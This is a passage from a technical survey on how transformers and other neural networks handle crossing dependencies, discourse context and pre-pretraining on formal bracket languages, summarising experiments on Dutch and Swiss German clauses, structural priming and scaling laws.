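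In 1985 Aravind Joshi proposed that natural languages need only slightly more than context-free power. Mildly context-sensitive grammars allow limited crossing dependencies and can still be parsed in polynomial time. Joshi's tree-adjoining grammars build sentences by inserting small trees into larger ones. The inserted tree has the same symbol at its root and at one of its leaves, so it can be inserted at a node with that symbol and put words on both sides of whatever was below it. A noun and its verb can therefore be added in one step and end up far apart.

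Combinatory categorial grammars have the same weak capacity but store most of the grammar in the words. Each word has a category that states what it needs and on which side. A/B needs a B on its right to form an A, and A\B needs a B on its left. In the Swiss German clause, the two verbs could have these categories:

- aastriiche: VP\NP(acc)
- hälfed: ((S\NP(nom))\NP(dat))/VP

"Hälfed" is looking for a complete verb phrase, but "aastriiche" still lacks its object. A rule called crossed composition lets them combine anyway:

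A/B followed by B\C gives A\C

The resulting two-verb cluster has the category ((S\NP(nom))\NP(dat))\NP(acc), so it combines first with the nearest noun phrase, "es huus", then with "em Hans", and finally with "mer". Each noun phrase has the case its verb requires, and the links between the verbs and their objects cross.

A third formalism makes the divided phrases explicit. In a multiple context-free grammar, a nonterminal can produce several separate strings. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds (2022), in *Discontinuous Constituency and BERT*, use one to generate Dutch clauses. Two of its rules are essentially

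SUB(x, y) ← NP(x) INF(y)

SUB(xz, yu) ← NP(x) RV(y) SUB(z, u)

INF is an infinitive, and RV is a verb such as "help" or "teach" that takes another clause. The first rule can produce the pair ("the dog", "eat"). The second rule adds a noun before the existing nouns and a verb before the existing verbs, giving ("the student the dog", "teach eat"). The nouns and verbs are in the same order, so the student teaches and the dog eats.

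A parsing table for such a grammar needs entries with four positions, for a phrase that covers words i to j and words k to l. Joining two of these entries in a tree-adjoining grammar can involve six positions, so the worst-case running time for a sentence of n words grows with n⁶, compared with n³ for a CFG. For 25 words, that is about 244 million steps instead of 15,625, ignoring the number of rules. Yadav and colleagues cite a broad grammar of English from a more powerful family with a worst case of n²⁸, but the parser's average running time was close to cubic.

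Crossing does not seem especially hard for people either. In two online experiments, Yadav, Frank and colleagues confirmed a 1986 finding that German speakers find the nested clauses harder than Dutch speakers find the crossing ones. They attribute the difference to memory, since the longest link in a three-verb sentence covers six positions in German and four in Dutch.

### How often dependencies cross

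Researchers count crossings in dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. A tree is projective if each word and all its direct and indirect dependents form an unbroken stretch of the sentence. In two common versions of the English Penn Treebank, over 99% of sentences are projective, according to *Global Transition-based Non-projective Dependency Parsing* (2018). In German and Dutch treebanks, about 30% of sentences contain a crossing, according to *Are crossing dependencies really scarce?* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Gómez-Rodríguez and Esteban, 2017). *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Alemany-Puig, 2026) cites a figure of almost 75% non-projective sentences for an Ancient Greek treebank that includes poetry.

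The figures depend partly on the annotators' theory, and some theories allow no crossings in English. They also cover more than the Swiss German pattern. *Assessing Corpus Evidence for Formal and Psycholinguistic Constraints on Nonprojectivity* (Yadav, Husain and Futrell, 2022) gives the example "I think a person arrived who you know", in which "arrived" interrupts the phrase "a person who you know". A CFG can generate this string, but it cannot treat the interrupted phrase as one unit. The 30% figure is therefore evidence about sentence structures, and it is weak evidence of how often clauses like Shieber's occur.

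Crossings are still much rarer than chance would produce. Two links that share no word cross in one third of all possible word orders. For a random tree over n words in random order, this gives an expected number of crossings of

(n−1)(n−2)(n−3) / 6n

or about 48 for a 20-word sentence. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues compared real sentences in 30 languages with baselines of this kind and found far fewer crossings.

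Interrupted phrases also rarely have more than one gap. In a Danish treebank, only 0.17% of the trees contained a phrase with two. This apparent limit may follow from how rare crossings are and how short most links are, rather than from the grammatical limit on gaps that mildly context-sensitive theories propose. Yadav, Husain and Futrell compared real trees from 56 languages with random rearrangements that had the same number of crossings and the same link lengths, and found no substantial difference in the number of gaps. They could only generate the random trees for sentences of up to 11 words.

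### Phrases in two pieces

Interrupted phrases change what researchers should look for inside a network. In the Swiss German clause, "es huus" and "aastriiche" form the phrase "paint the house", but "hälfed" comes between them. An ordinary parsing table has no entry for this phrase, because the span from "es huus" to "aastriiche" also contains "hälfed".

A network could still store phrases at span ends, in a modified form. Reading from left to right, it has processed the whole phrase once it reaches "aastriiche", so it could store the phrase type there. To build anything further from the phrase, it may also need the position of the first piece. It could keep a partial record at "huus", copy the object's features to the verb, or do both. A probe that reads only the two outer ends of a span, like the one Zhao and colleagues used for the inside-outside probabilities, would be incomplete, because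 a phrase in two pieces has four ends to read.

Boundary attention would have to change more. Attention to the nearest earlier phrase end helps only when each phrase joins the one just before it. In a crossing clause, the noun that a verb needs is further back, behind words that belong to other unfinished phrases. The distances also follow a different pattern. For three nouns followed directly by three one-word verbs, they are

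| | First verb | Second verb | Third verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Crossing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In a clause with k nouns and k verbs, every crossing link has length k. Allen-Zhu and Li's measure could miss these links because it subtracts a head's average attention at each distance. If every clause in the data had three verbs, the subtraction would remove the attention that connects the verbs to their nouns. A fair test would have to vary the number of verbs.

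Attention's formula allows links to cross as well as nest. If the vectors encoded that a word was the second noun or the second verb, a single head could connect the two. A parser that uses a stack would need an extra mechanism to do this. Parsing the strings of a CFG doesn't require crossing links, so the attention patterns of networks trained on CFGs may look more like a stack or a parsing table than those of a network trained on Dutch.

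### Copying, crossing and shuffling

Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, tested transformers on Shieber's pattern and several related ones. For the crossing and nested patterns, a network had to predict at each position which letters could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. The training strings had blocks of up to 50 of each letter. The table gives the percentage of strings correct, including in tests where at least one block was longer than any in training.

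| Pattern | Network | 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, aⁿ bᵐ cᵐ dⁿ | Transformer with position vectors | 99.8 | 6.5 | 0 |
| | Transformer without them | 100 | 98.0 | 23.0 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Crossing, aⁿ bᵐ cⁿ dᵐ | Transformer with position vectors | 100 | 7.2 | 0 |
| | Transformer without them | 100 | 92.3 | 27.0 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 99.2 | 81.3 |

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The transformers learned the crossing pattern about as well as the nested one and failed at similar lengths, so crossing itself was not what limited them.

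In one of the crossing networks, a head had each c attend to the a's and other c's, and each d to the b's and other d's. On average, 93% of the attention went to these letters. But each c attended to all the a's about equally, which is enough for the task because it only requires comparing the sizes of the two blocks. A Dutch sentence requires more, since the second verb goes with one particular noun.

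In the copying task, transformers had to distinguish strings of the form ww, such as abbabb, from random strings. They scored 99.5% when w had up to 11 letters, the lengths used in training, but only 51.3% with 12 letters, where guessing gives 50%. They did no better on palindromes, in which the matching letters are nested, scoring 99.5% and 50.4%. In the copying network whose attention Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld examined, attention was strongest to the matching letter in the other half 93.4% of the time. They did not study the rest of the network, so they could not establish how much it relied on these links.

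They also tested a scrambled version of the crossing pattern, in which the letters can come in any order as long as there are as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. This resembles a language of shuffled brackets, where every bracket needs a partner but pairs may cross, as in ([)]. With two types of bracket, that language is not context-free, because if we keep only the strings with all the round openings first, then the square openings, the round closings and the square closings, we get Shieber's pattern. Yet two counters are enough to recognise it, whereas recognising correctly nested brackets requires a record of their order. A language can therefore lie outside the context-free class and still be simple for a network that counts. Transformers classified the scrambled strings perfectly at the training lengths, but their F1 score fell to about 60 on strings with one more of each letter.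 *Injecting structural hints* (2023) uses crossing brackets as training data before natural text.

### Artificial languages with words and phrases

Letter patterns lack nearly all the other features of sentences. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2025) uses 96 artificial languages built from a generalized categorial grammar, which can describe crossing dependencies. The languages included object relative clauses but no cross-serial dependencies.

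*Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, adds these constructions. It uses 32 languages with different word orders, mostly English vocabulary, and case markers after the nouns. The researchers trained small networks of about 200,000 parameters on 70,000 sentences of three to eight tokens, including simple crossing clauses with three nouns and two verbs. The test sentences either combined crossing with relative clauses or used a fourth noun and a third verb.

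| Test sentences | Transformer | Simple recurrent network with a stack |
|---|---|---|
| Short, as in training | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 9–10 tokens | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| 10–20 tokens | 289 | 249 |
| Crossing with a relative clause | 287 | 299 |
| Crossing with a nested relative clause | 420 | 438 |

The numbers are perplexities, averaged over the 32 languages. The stack in the last column is a trainable memory that blends the results of several possible actions. A more powerful stack, which keeps those results separate, made the transformer worse on every test with longer sentences.

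El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that the networks struggle with crossing, but the transformer did no worse on crossing clauses with a relative clause than on the general set of longer sentences. The main difficulty may have been generalising to longer sentences from ones of at most eight tokens. Testing a matched set of nested clauses would help separate the effect of crossing from that of length. Perplexity also cannot show whether a network paired the nouns and verbs correctly, since a sentence with the right sequence of cases could score well even if the network had not paired them.

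### Dutch verbs in pretrained models

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds tested the pairing in two Dutch BERT-family models, BERTje and RobBERT. They trained a probe on 10,000 natural sentences from a Dutch treebank to choose each verb's subject from the noun phrases in the sentence. They then applied the probe to sentences from their grammar, such as one meaning "the teacher sees the student teach the dog to eat the exercises".

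The BERTje probe chose the correct subject for 97.6% of verbs in new treebank sentences but only 43.1% in the generated crossing clauses. For RobBERT, the figures were 92.5% and 29.2%. BERTje's accuracy fell with depth, from 92.2% on the shallowest generated clauses to 66.4% with one more level and 23% with four more. RobBERT often seemed to treat the noun just before an infinitive as its subject, which fails when an object comes between the subject and the infinitive.

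Kogkalidis and Wijnholds interpret this as a failure of the models to learn the crossing dependencies. The probe might also have contributed to the errors, because its training sentences may have contained few deep verb clusters. After the researchers fine-tuned the models and probes on just 30 generated clauses, one for each structure, accuracy rose to 68.5% for BERTje and 36.7% for RobBERT. Odd meanings, as in "the dog helps the student teach the duck to eat the exercises", also removed clues that normally help readers. Both models date from around 2020 and are far smaller than current language models, so their errors are weak evidence about what larger models can do with Dutch.

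## Context beyond the sentence

The crossing dependencies in a Dutch clause all lie within one sentence, but natural text also has many dependencies between sentences. Text generated from a grammar has no dependencies between its strings.

### Independent strings

Allen-Zhu and Li put a start marker before each cfg3 string and an end marker after it, joined the strings end to end, and cut the result at random into the 512-token training windows. A window of cfg3f text therefore usually holds parts of two or three strings. The grammar generates each string separately, so for any two strings s₁ and s₂

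P(s₂ | s₁) = P(s₂)

A network that has learned the grammar can ignore everything before the latest start marker without losing any accuracy.

Collections of natural text also join unrelated documents, but one document usually has many sentences. These share people, objects, a topic, vocabulary and often syntax. Here is a short example:

*Two men stood on the hill, and one of them had a telescope. Nora saw the man with the telescope. He waved. The other man didn't.*

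The pronoun "he" gets its meaning from the second sentence, and the third shows that "didn't" is short for "didn't wave". The first sentence settles the attachment of "with the telescope" because it introduces two men, and the phrase tells the reader which of them Nora saw. If the passage began "A man stood on the hill, and Nora had a telescope", the same phrase would describe how she saw him. A PCFG gives each attachment the same probability in both passages.

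### How people use the previous sentence

Around 1980, an influential theory held that readers first choose an analysis by structure alone. Under Lyn Frazier's principle of minimal attachment, they build the tree with the fewest nodes. Rayner, Carlson and Frazier tested this in 1983 with "The burglar blew open the safe with the dynamite" and a version that ended in "diamonds". In the second version, the last phrase attaches to "safe", which requires an extra noun-phrase node, and people took longer to read it.

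Stephen Crain and Mark Steedman objected that these sentences had no context. People say "the safe with the diamonds" to pick out one safe among several, but when the sentence appears alone, no safes have been mentioned. In an earlier experiment, Crain had asked people to judge sentences as they unfolded, and found that the number of possible referents in the preceding text could create or remove a garden path. Niv gives a well-known example in *A Computational Model of Syntactic Processing*. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is very hard to understand alone, but its structure is clear after a passage about two horses, one raced past a meadow and the other past a barn.

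Altmann, in *The Resolution of Local Syntactic Ambiguity by the Human Sentence Processing Mechanism*, reports a repeat of the burglar experiment with short introductions, which differed only in whether the burglar found "two safes" or "a safe and a jewelry box". With two safes, people read the diamonds sentence 230 milliseconds faster than with one. They also read it 348 milliseconds faster than the dynamite sentence, the opposite of what minimal attachment predicts.

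The introductions made no significant difference to the dynamite sentence. Altmann's explanation is that "with the dynamite" is meant to add new information about an action the reader already knows of, but neither introduction had mentioned blowing anything open. In a second experiment, readers knew about the explosion in advance, and context affected both sentences, by 358 milliseconds for the dynamite sentence and 113 for the diamonds sentence.

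The wording of the introduction also mattered. A sentence that begins "The policeman told the woman that he had his doubts about" can end in "her clever alibi" or in "to tell the truth". With the second ending, "that he had his doubts about" identifies which woman he told. Reading times for the two versions differed by only 31 milliseconds when the introduction said that the policeman "had his doubts about" one of two women. The difference was 385 milliseconds when it said that he "was suspicious of" her, because readers had to infer that she was the woman he had doubts about.

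*Interaction with context during human sentence processing* (Altmann and Steedman, 1988) starts from the hypothesis that people interpret a sentence more or less word by word, so the parser can choose the analysis that best fits what the reader already knows. According to a later summary in *On not being led down the kindergarten path*, a suitable context weakens garden-path effects and can eliminate them.

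A parser that sees one sentence at a time cannot always assign the right probabilities to its analyses, however good its grammar. The experiments do not show how often this matters in ordinary text, because the researchers wrote the passages to show the effect. Hindle and Rooth's word preferences usually gave the right analysis without information from earlier sentences.

### Dependence over distance

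Mutual information measures how much one token reveals about another:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero if X and Y are independent, as two tokens from different synthetic strings are.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, study how mutual information falls with the distance d between two tokens. In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it. At each step, a token's influence shrinks by about the same factor λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Mutual information is proportional to the square of the remaining influence, so it falls exponentially:

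I ∝ λ^(2d)

Lin and Tegmark prove that the decay is also exponential for hidden Markov models, and therefore for every probabilistic regular grammar.

In a context-free tree, two tokens are related through their nearest common ancestor. If every symbol produces q others, this ancestor is typically about log_q d levels up, so the path between the tokens has about 2 log_q d steps. Putting this number of steps in place of d gives a power law:

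I ∝ λ^(4 log_q d) = d^(−k), where k = 4 ln(1/λ) / ln q

For example, let λ be 0.8 and q be 2. When the distance increases from 10 tokens to 20, the mutual information falls to 41% of its earlier value in the tree, but to about 1% in the chain. Not every CFG produces a power law, since regular grammars are also context-free. In the cfg3 data, even a slow decay would stop at the end of the string.

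Lin and Tegmark measured mutual information between characters in English magazine articles, a French collection and Wikipedia, and found rough power laws in all three. Much of the long-range information seemed to come from poems in the French text and from markup in the Wikipedia text. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputes the result. For one of the collections Lin and Tegmark used, it reports exponential decay up to about 10 characters and then a slow decline, which could easily be mistaken for a power law.

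Even a genuine power law need not come from a context-free tree. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025), Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues tested the steps of the argument on about a million parsed sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Quantity | What the argument assumes | What the parse trees show |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between two nodes | Falls exponentially with their distance in the tree | Falls as a power law |
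| Distance between two words in the sentence | Grows exponentially with their distance in the tree | Grows as roughly the 0.72 power |
| The contents of two phrases with known labels | Independent of each other | Correlated, even far apart in the tree |

Wikipedia sentences and a Japanese treebank gave similar results. The second row reflects the lopsided shape of real parse trees, in which a long path may connect words that are close together. Nakaishi and colleagues also generated sentences from a PCFG estimated from the same newspaper trees, but these were too short for the exponential decay in the tree to appear. The argument might work better for whole texts, which divide into sections and paragraphs. Collections annotated for discourse structure are still too small to test this.

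Nakaishi and colleagues also say that a model's ability to learn PCFGs "will not account for" its ability to learn natural syntax. Their measurements are of trees, not networks, so they do not establish this. A network could still use the same mechanism on data with different statistics, although the power law is not a reason to expect that it would.

### Scaling laws without a grammar

In the fixed-tree grammars of Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, next-token loss fell as a power of the amount of training data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts a similar power law for natural text without assuming any tree.

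Their argument needs two statistics. The first is the strength of the correlation between tokens n positions apart, which they take from the table of how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than chance would predict. Suppose that it falls as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens contains random noise of size about P^(−1/2), so a network can detect the correlation only up to the distance n* at which signal and noise are equal:

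n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second statistic is the uncertainty about the next token when the previous n are known. Suppose that it approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If a network quickly learns to use all the context within n*, what remains of its excess loss comes from the context beyond n*:

excess loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

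| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (correlation) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent of the loss, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Increase in usable context from ten times as much data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Reduction in excess loss from twice as much data | 12% | 9% |

They then trained GPT-2-style transformers on both collections and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories, with varying amounts of data. The losses declined at close to the predicted rates. When the researchers used β and γ to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths, the curves roughly overlapped.

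The prediction depends partly on neural networks. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because nobody can count every possible context of 20 words. Other kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The test also covered only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, and the calculation uses only the shorter range.

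Still, the result weakens one possible argument for extending findings from synthetic grammars to natural language. Any data with these two statistics should produce the same power-law learning curve in a network that learns quickly enough, whatever the source of the correlations. Such a curve on text therefore does not show that the network is learning a tree level by level, as it does on a grammar.

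### Repeated constructions

Syntax also carries over from one sentence to the next. English speakers can say "the woman gave the man the book" (a double object) or "the woman gave the book to the man" (a prepositional object). People who have just encountered one form are more likely to use it, an effect called structural priming. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) describes two compatible explanations. The structure may remain briefly active in memory, or encountering it may change a speaker's longer-term expectations.

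With a language model, researchers can measure priming directly from probabilities. In *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), the model reads a first sentence, the prime, and then assigns probabilities to both forms of a target sentence. Dividing by their sum gives the share of the prepositional form:

P_N(PO | prime) = P(PO | prime) / [P(PO | prime) + P(DO | prime)]

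The model shows priming if this share is higher after a prepositional prime than after a double-object one. The difference is exactly zero for strings drawn independently from a known PCFG.

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) found that priming in language models is stronger when the prime contains rarer elements and when its words are related to those of the target. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) tested for priming in generated text by giving seven models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters a prime followed by a fragment such as "The student sent the". All seven produced both the double object and the prepositional form more often after a matching prime than after an unrelated construction or no prime. The rarer double object increased more in relative terms, and the prepositional form increased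 more in absolute terms.

Priming was generally stronger when the fragment repeated a noun from the prime. Pucci and colleagues interpret this as an effect of coherence, but acknowledge that the repetition alone may cause it. Their automatic classifier made many mistakes recognising the two constructions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

An analysis that a sentence has ruled out can prime later text too. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, used garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". After this sentence, models were more likely to treat "the baby" as the object in "While the nurse washed the baby". With punctuation and verb choice controlled for, the effect averaged 0.72 nats, about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

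A left-to-right transformer computes the activations at "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and cannot revise them afterwards. Ding replaced these activations with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is clearly the subject of "ran". This left only 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the activations of the main clause barely changed the effect. This is causal evidence that models processing later text use information stored at a phrase, including an analysis of the phrase that turned out to be wrong. Ding also found an opposite effect, in which a surprising resolution made models less surprised by later garden paths, so the two effects can partly cancel out.

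### Attention with other work to do

Many operations besides parsing help a network predict natural text. Allen-Zhu and Li mention two kinds of attention head that other researchers had found in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A name-mover head helps GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Neither kind is much use to a network trained on cfg3, because every short sequence of the grammar's three tokens recurs constantly with different continuations, and none of the tokens refers to anything.

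This makes an attention pattern harder to interpret in a pretrained model. Suppose that, in the passage about Nora, a head attends strongly from "he" to "telescope", the last word of a noun phrase. The measure of boundary attention would count this whether the head was combining phrases, identifying what "he" refers to, or gathering information about the topic.

The operations also share a limited number of attention heads and a limited activation width. On cfg3, a network can use nearly all of this capacity for the grammar. A pretrained model could contain the same parsing mechanism but use only a small part of its attention for it. To find that part, researchers could give the model the same sentence twice, once after its real context and once after an unrelated one. Attention used only for parsing should change less than attention that tracks reference or topic.

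## Whether training on formal languages helps with natural language

A more direct way to connect artificial and natural data is to train the same network on both, first on a formal language and then on text. Researchers call the first phase pre-pretraining, and it is usually short. If the network then learns the text faster than one that started from random weights, it learned something useful from the formal language.

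The network may have gained a skill without gaining a way of parsing. For example, tracking open brackets could teach it to look far back in its input, which helps with text in many ways unrelated to phrases. Such a transfer of skill would not show that findings transfer, meaning that a mechanism observed in grammar-trained transformers, such as storage at span ends, also operates in models trained on text. A network could benefit from brackets and still parse English in a completely new way, and a language model could store phrases at their ends even if training on cfg3 first would not have helped it. To show that findings transfer in these experiments, researchers would have to identify a mechanism before the switch to text, find it again afterwards, and show that the network's predictions depend on it.

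### Nested and crossing brackets

In *Injecting structural hints*, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks the size of GPT-2 small on about a billion tokens from one of four artificial languages, each with a vocabulary of 500 tokens.

- Nested: 250 types of bracket, always correctly nested.
- Crossing: the same brackets, but pairs may cross, so the language is not context-free. The distances between partners follow the same distribution as in the nested language.
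- Repeating: ten random tokens, then the same ten again.
- Random: tokens drawn independently.

Each network then trained on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. In all three languages, networks that started with crossing brackets reached the lowest perplexity, followed in order by those that started with nested brackets, repetition and random tokens.

Even a little crossing helped. When 1% of the opening brackets in the nested language could have a partner that broke the nesting, later perplexity improved by about 5 points on average, and with 10% it improved by about 9. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky connect this to the theory that human language is mostly context-free with a few exceptions. But freely crossing brackets do not form phrases, so a network that learns them has no tree to build. The result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the network benefits from practice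 at linking distant tokens.

A network first trained on random tokens did better on text when the token frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution than when they were equal, even though none of the tokens appeared in the text. Combining Zipfian frequencies with the bracket languages helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Perplexity was the only measure, so the experiment does not show which aspects of language the networks learned better. The baseline, training on random tokens first, is also weak because it can be worse than skipping the first phase.

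### Languages that a transformer can count

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) compared training on formal languages first with skipping that first phase. Their "expressivity hypothesis" is that a useful formal language should have hierarchical structure and be definable in C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting the tokens that meet some condition. A transformer can carry out any C-RASP program, and earlier research had suggested that transformers trained on a language definable in C-RASP also handle longer strings than they saw in training.

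Crossing brackets meet the second condition because counters are enough to recognise them. Nested brackets of a single type are also definable, since only their number matters. Nested brackets of several types are not, because a C-RASP program can carry only O(log n) bits from the first half of a string to the second. That is too few to record the order of n opening brackets. The copying language, in which every string consists of two identical halves, fails for the same reason.

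Hu and colleagues trained networks with 160 million parameters first on one of these languages and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. They also tried starting with web text or random integers instead of a formal language. For each formal language, the table gives the results from the amount of training on it that worked best.

| First phase | Loss on web text | Text steps saved per first-phase step | BLiMP accuracy (%) | Loss on repeated lists |
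|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | – | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| Nested brackets, 1 type | 3.760 | 3.0 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | 3.743 | 3.6 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | 3.741 | 7.2 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| Copying | 3.792 | −0.3 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Web text | 3.754 | 6.7 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | −6.0 | 71.2 | 3.409 |

BLiMP tests grammar with sentence pairs such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The last column is for a retrieval test, in which a short passage contains the same list of nouns twice.

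Crossing and nested brackets with 64 types led to nearly the same loss, but crossing brackets needed only half as much first-phase training. Training on more than the best amount of brackets made the later loss worse. The 0.8-point gain in grammar from crossing brackets is uncertain, because the scores varied by 0.7 points with them and 1.1 points without them. The gain in retrieval was far larger than the variation.

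Hu and colleagues also generated strings that matched the crossing-bracket strings in how often single tokens, pairs or triples appeared, but ignored the rule for matching brackets. Training on these strings helped less than training on the original ones, so the benefit depends partly on links between more distant tokens.

A billion-parameter network trained first on crossing brackets needed 33% fewer tokens to match the final loss of a network without that initial training (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion). *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference in final loss was only about 0.6%, or 2% in perplexity. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to many tokens.

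### Brackets with landmarks

Crossing brackets bear little resemblance to sentences. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, designed a formal language closer to linguists' descriptions of a clause. Their generator, MP-STRUCT, builds a clause from a verb, two determiners and two nouns. It makes the subject agree in number with the head of the clause, moves the subject and sometimes a question phrase to the left, and leaves a marker called a trace where each started. It then removes the words, leaving only the brackets, labels, features and traces.

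MP-STRUCT was tested on billion-parameter networks, which trained on the formal language for 500 steps before 25,000 steps of web text, with three random starts for each condition. It reduced the number of training steps needed by 29% on average, the same reduction as training first on crossing brackets. MP-STRUCT did not improve scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, which were 75.5% with it and 75.8% for networks trained only on text.

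A stripped-down version, MP-STRUCT Core, keeps the fixed arrangement of the clause and puts a special token beside each dependency as a landmark. It saved 31% of the steps and raised the BLiMP score to 76.4%, the same score as crossing brackets. According to Mita and colleagues, C-RASP cannot define this language, because the rule about adjacent landmarks involves two positions at once. MP-STRUCT Core's advantage over crossing brackets in steps saved is too small to be certain, since savings varied by five to seven percentage points between runs. But a language can evidently be about as useful as crossing brackets without meeting the C-RASP condition, which Hu and colleagues had presented as a tendency and not a strict requirement.

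Mita and colleagues think the landmarks help by showing which opening bracket belongs with a closing one. They acknowledge that the landmarks also enlarge the vocabulary, which could have an effect of its own.

They also looked for a preference for natural word order. Networks trained first on crossing brackets learned English text with its tokens reversed about as easily as normal text. Those trained first on MP-STRUCT learned the reversed text less easily. Phrases in MP-STRUCT always move to the left, so the networks may have learned a preference for one direction and no other grammar.

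### What the network keeps

Besides measuring loss, Hu and colleagues tested whether the attention heads that a network develops on brackets remain important after it learns text. They trained a 160-million-parameter network on crossing brackets and used a pruning algorithm to select the half of its heads that best preserved its performance on brackets. They then trained the complete network on web text and disabled the other half of the heads by fixing each at its average output.

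With only the selected heads, the network predicted text and judged grammar better than with a random half of its heads or the half that pruning had rejected, but not as well as with all of them. Removing the other heads harmed judgments about word forms more than judgments about syntax and meaning, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the bracket heads mostly handle syntax.

This is causal evidence that the network still uses the bracket heads, but it doesn't show what they do. Training on text updates every weight, so a head can stay important while its function changes. Even if a head's function stayed the same, that function might only be to gather earlier tokens, which would help with many things besides syntax.

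In *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) trained networks with 8 million parameters on bracket languages. They then trained only some of the weights on simple English stories, so the function computed by the frozen weights couldn't change. In their third language, brackets can cross, but each block of 16 tokens uses only eight bracket types, so a network can use the earlier tokens in a block to predict the later ones.

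| First language | Loss on English: embeddings retrained | Normalisation layers also retrained | Last transformer layer also retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Crossing | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Crossing, in blocks | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

A network trained on English from scratch reached a loss of 1.2. If English needed mostly the same computation as brackets, new embeddings should have closed most of this gap. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each stage of retraining covered only 13 million tokens of English. A network trained on English stories and then retrained on nested brackets in the same three stages learned them as well as one trained on them from scratch, with a loss of 3.3 for both. The network trained on English may therefore already have had most of what brackets require, unless its last layer learned this during retraining.

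The networks trained on brackets also did worse on a set of fill-in-the-blank questions written by GPT-4. The score is the average difference in log-probability between the right word and a wrong one. Even after all three stages of retraining, the best network trained on brackets scored 0.23, compared with 0.44 for the network trained on English from scratch. Budnikov and Yamshchikov used only ten questions for each type of knowledge, too few to show whether nested brackets helped with a particular area of grammar.

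### Larger models and more text

All these experiments used at most a billion parameters and fewer than two billion tokens of text. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of text each. They extended some of the 3-billion-parameter runs to 100 billion tokens and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 75.5 billion.

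The text came from four collections. One was entirely web pages, and the others also included varying amounts of code, mathematics and, in one case, academic papers. Before the text, most models had 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, of one of five kinds of data:

- crossing brackets
- MP-STRUCT Core
- neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step
- Set, in which the model reads a list and repeats it without the duplicates
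- ordinary text from the same collection, as a control.

Training on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. The gains averaged 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points at the three sizes. The control phase had little effect, with average changes between −0.2 and +0.4 points.

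The gains also lasted: models that had started with brackets were ahead in all 14 comparisons made during the longer runs, by an average of 1.0 to 1.3 points with 3 billion parameters and 0.6 with 7 billion. In one collection, a model that had started with brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens of text than an ordinary model did after 84 billion.

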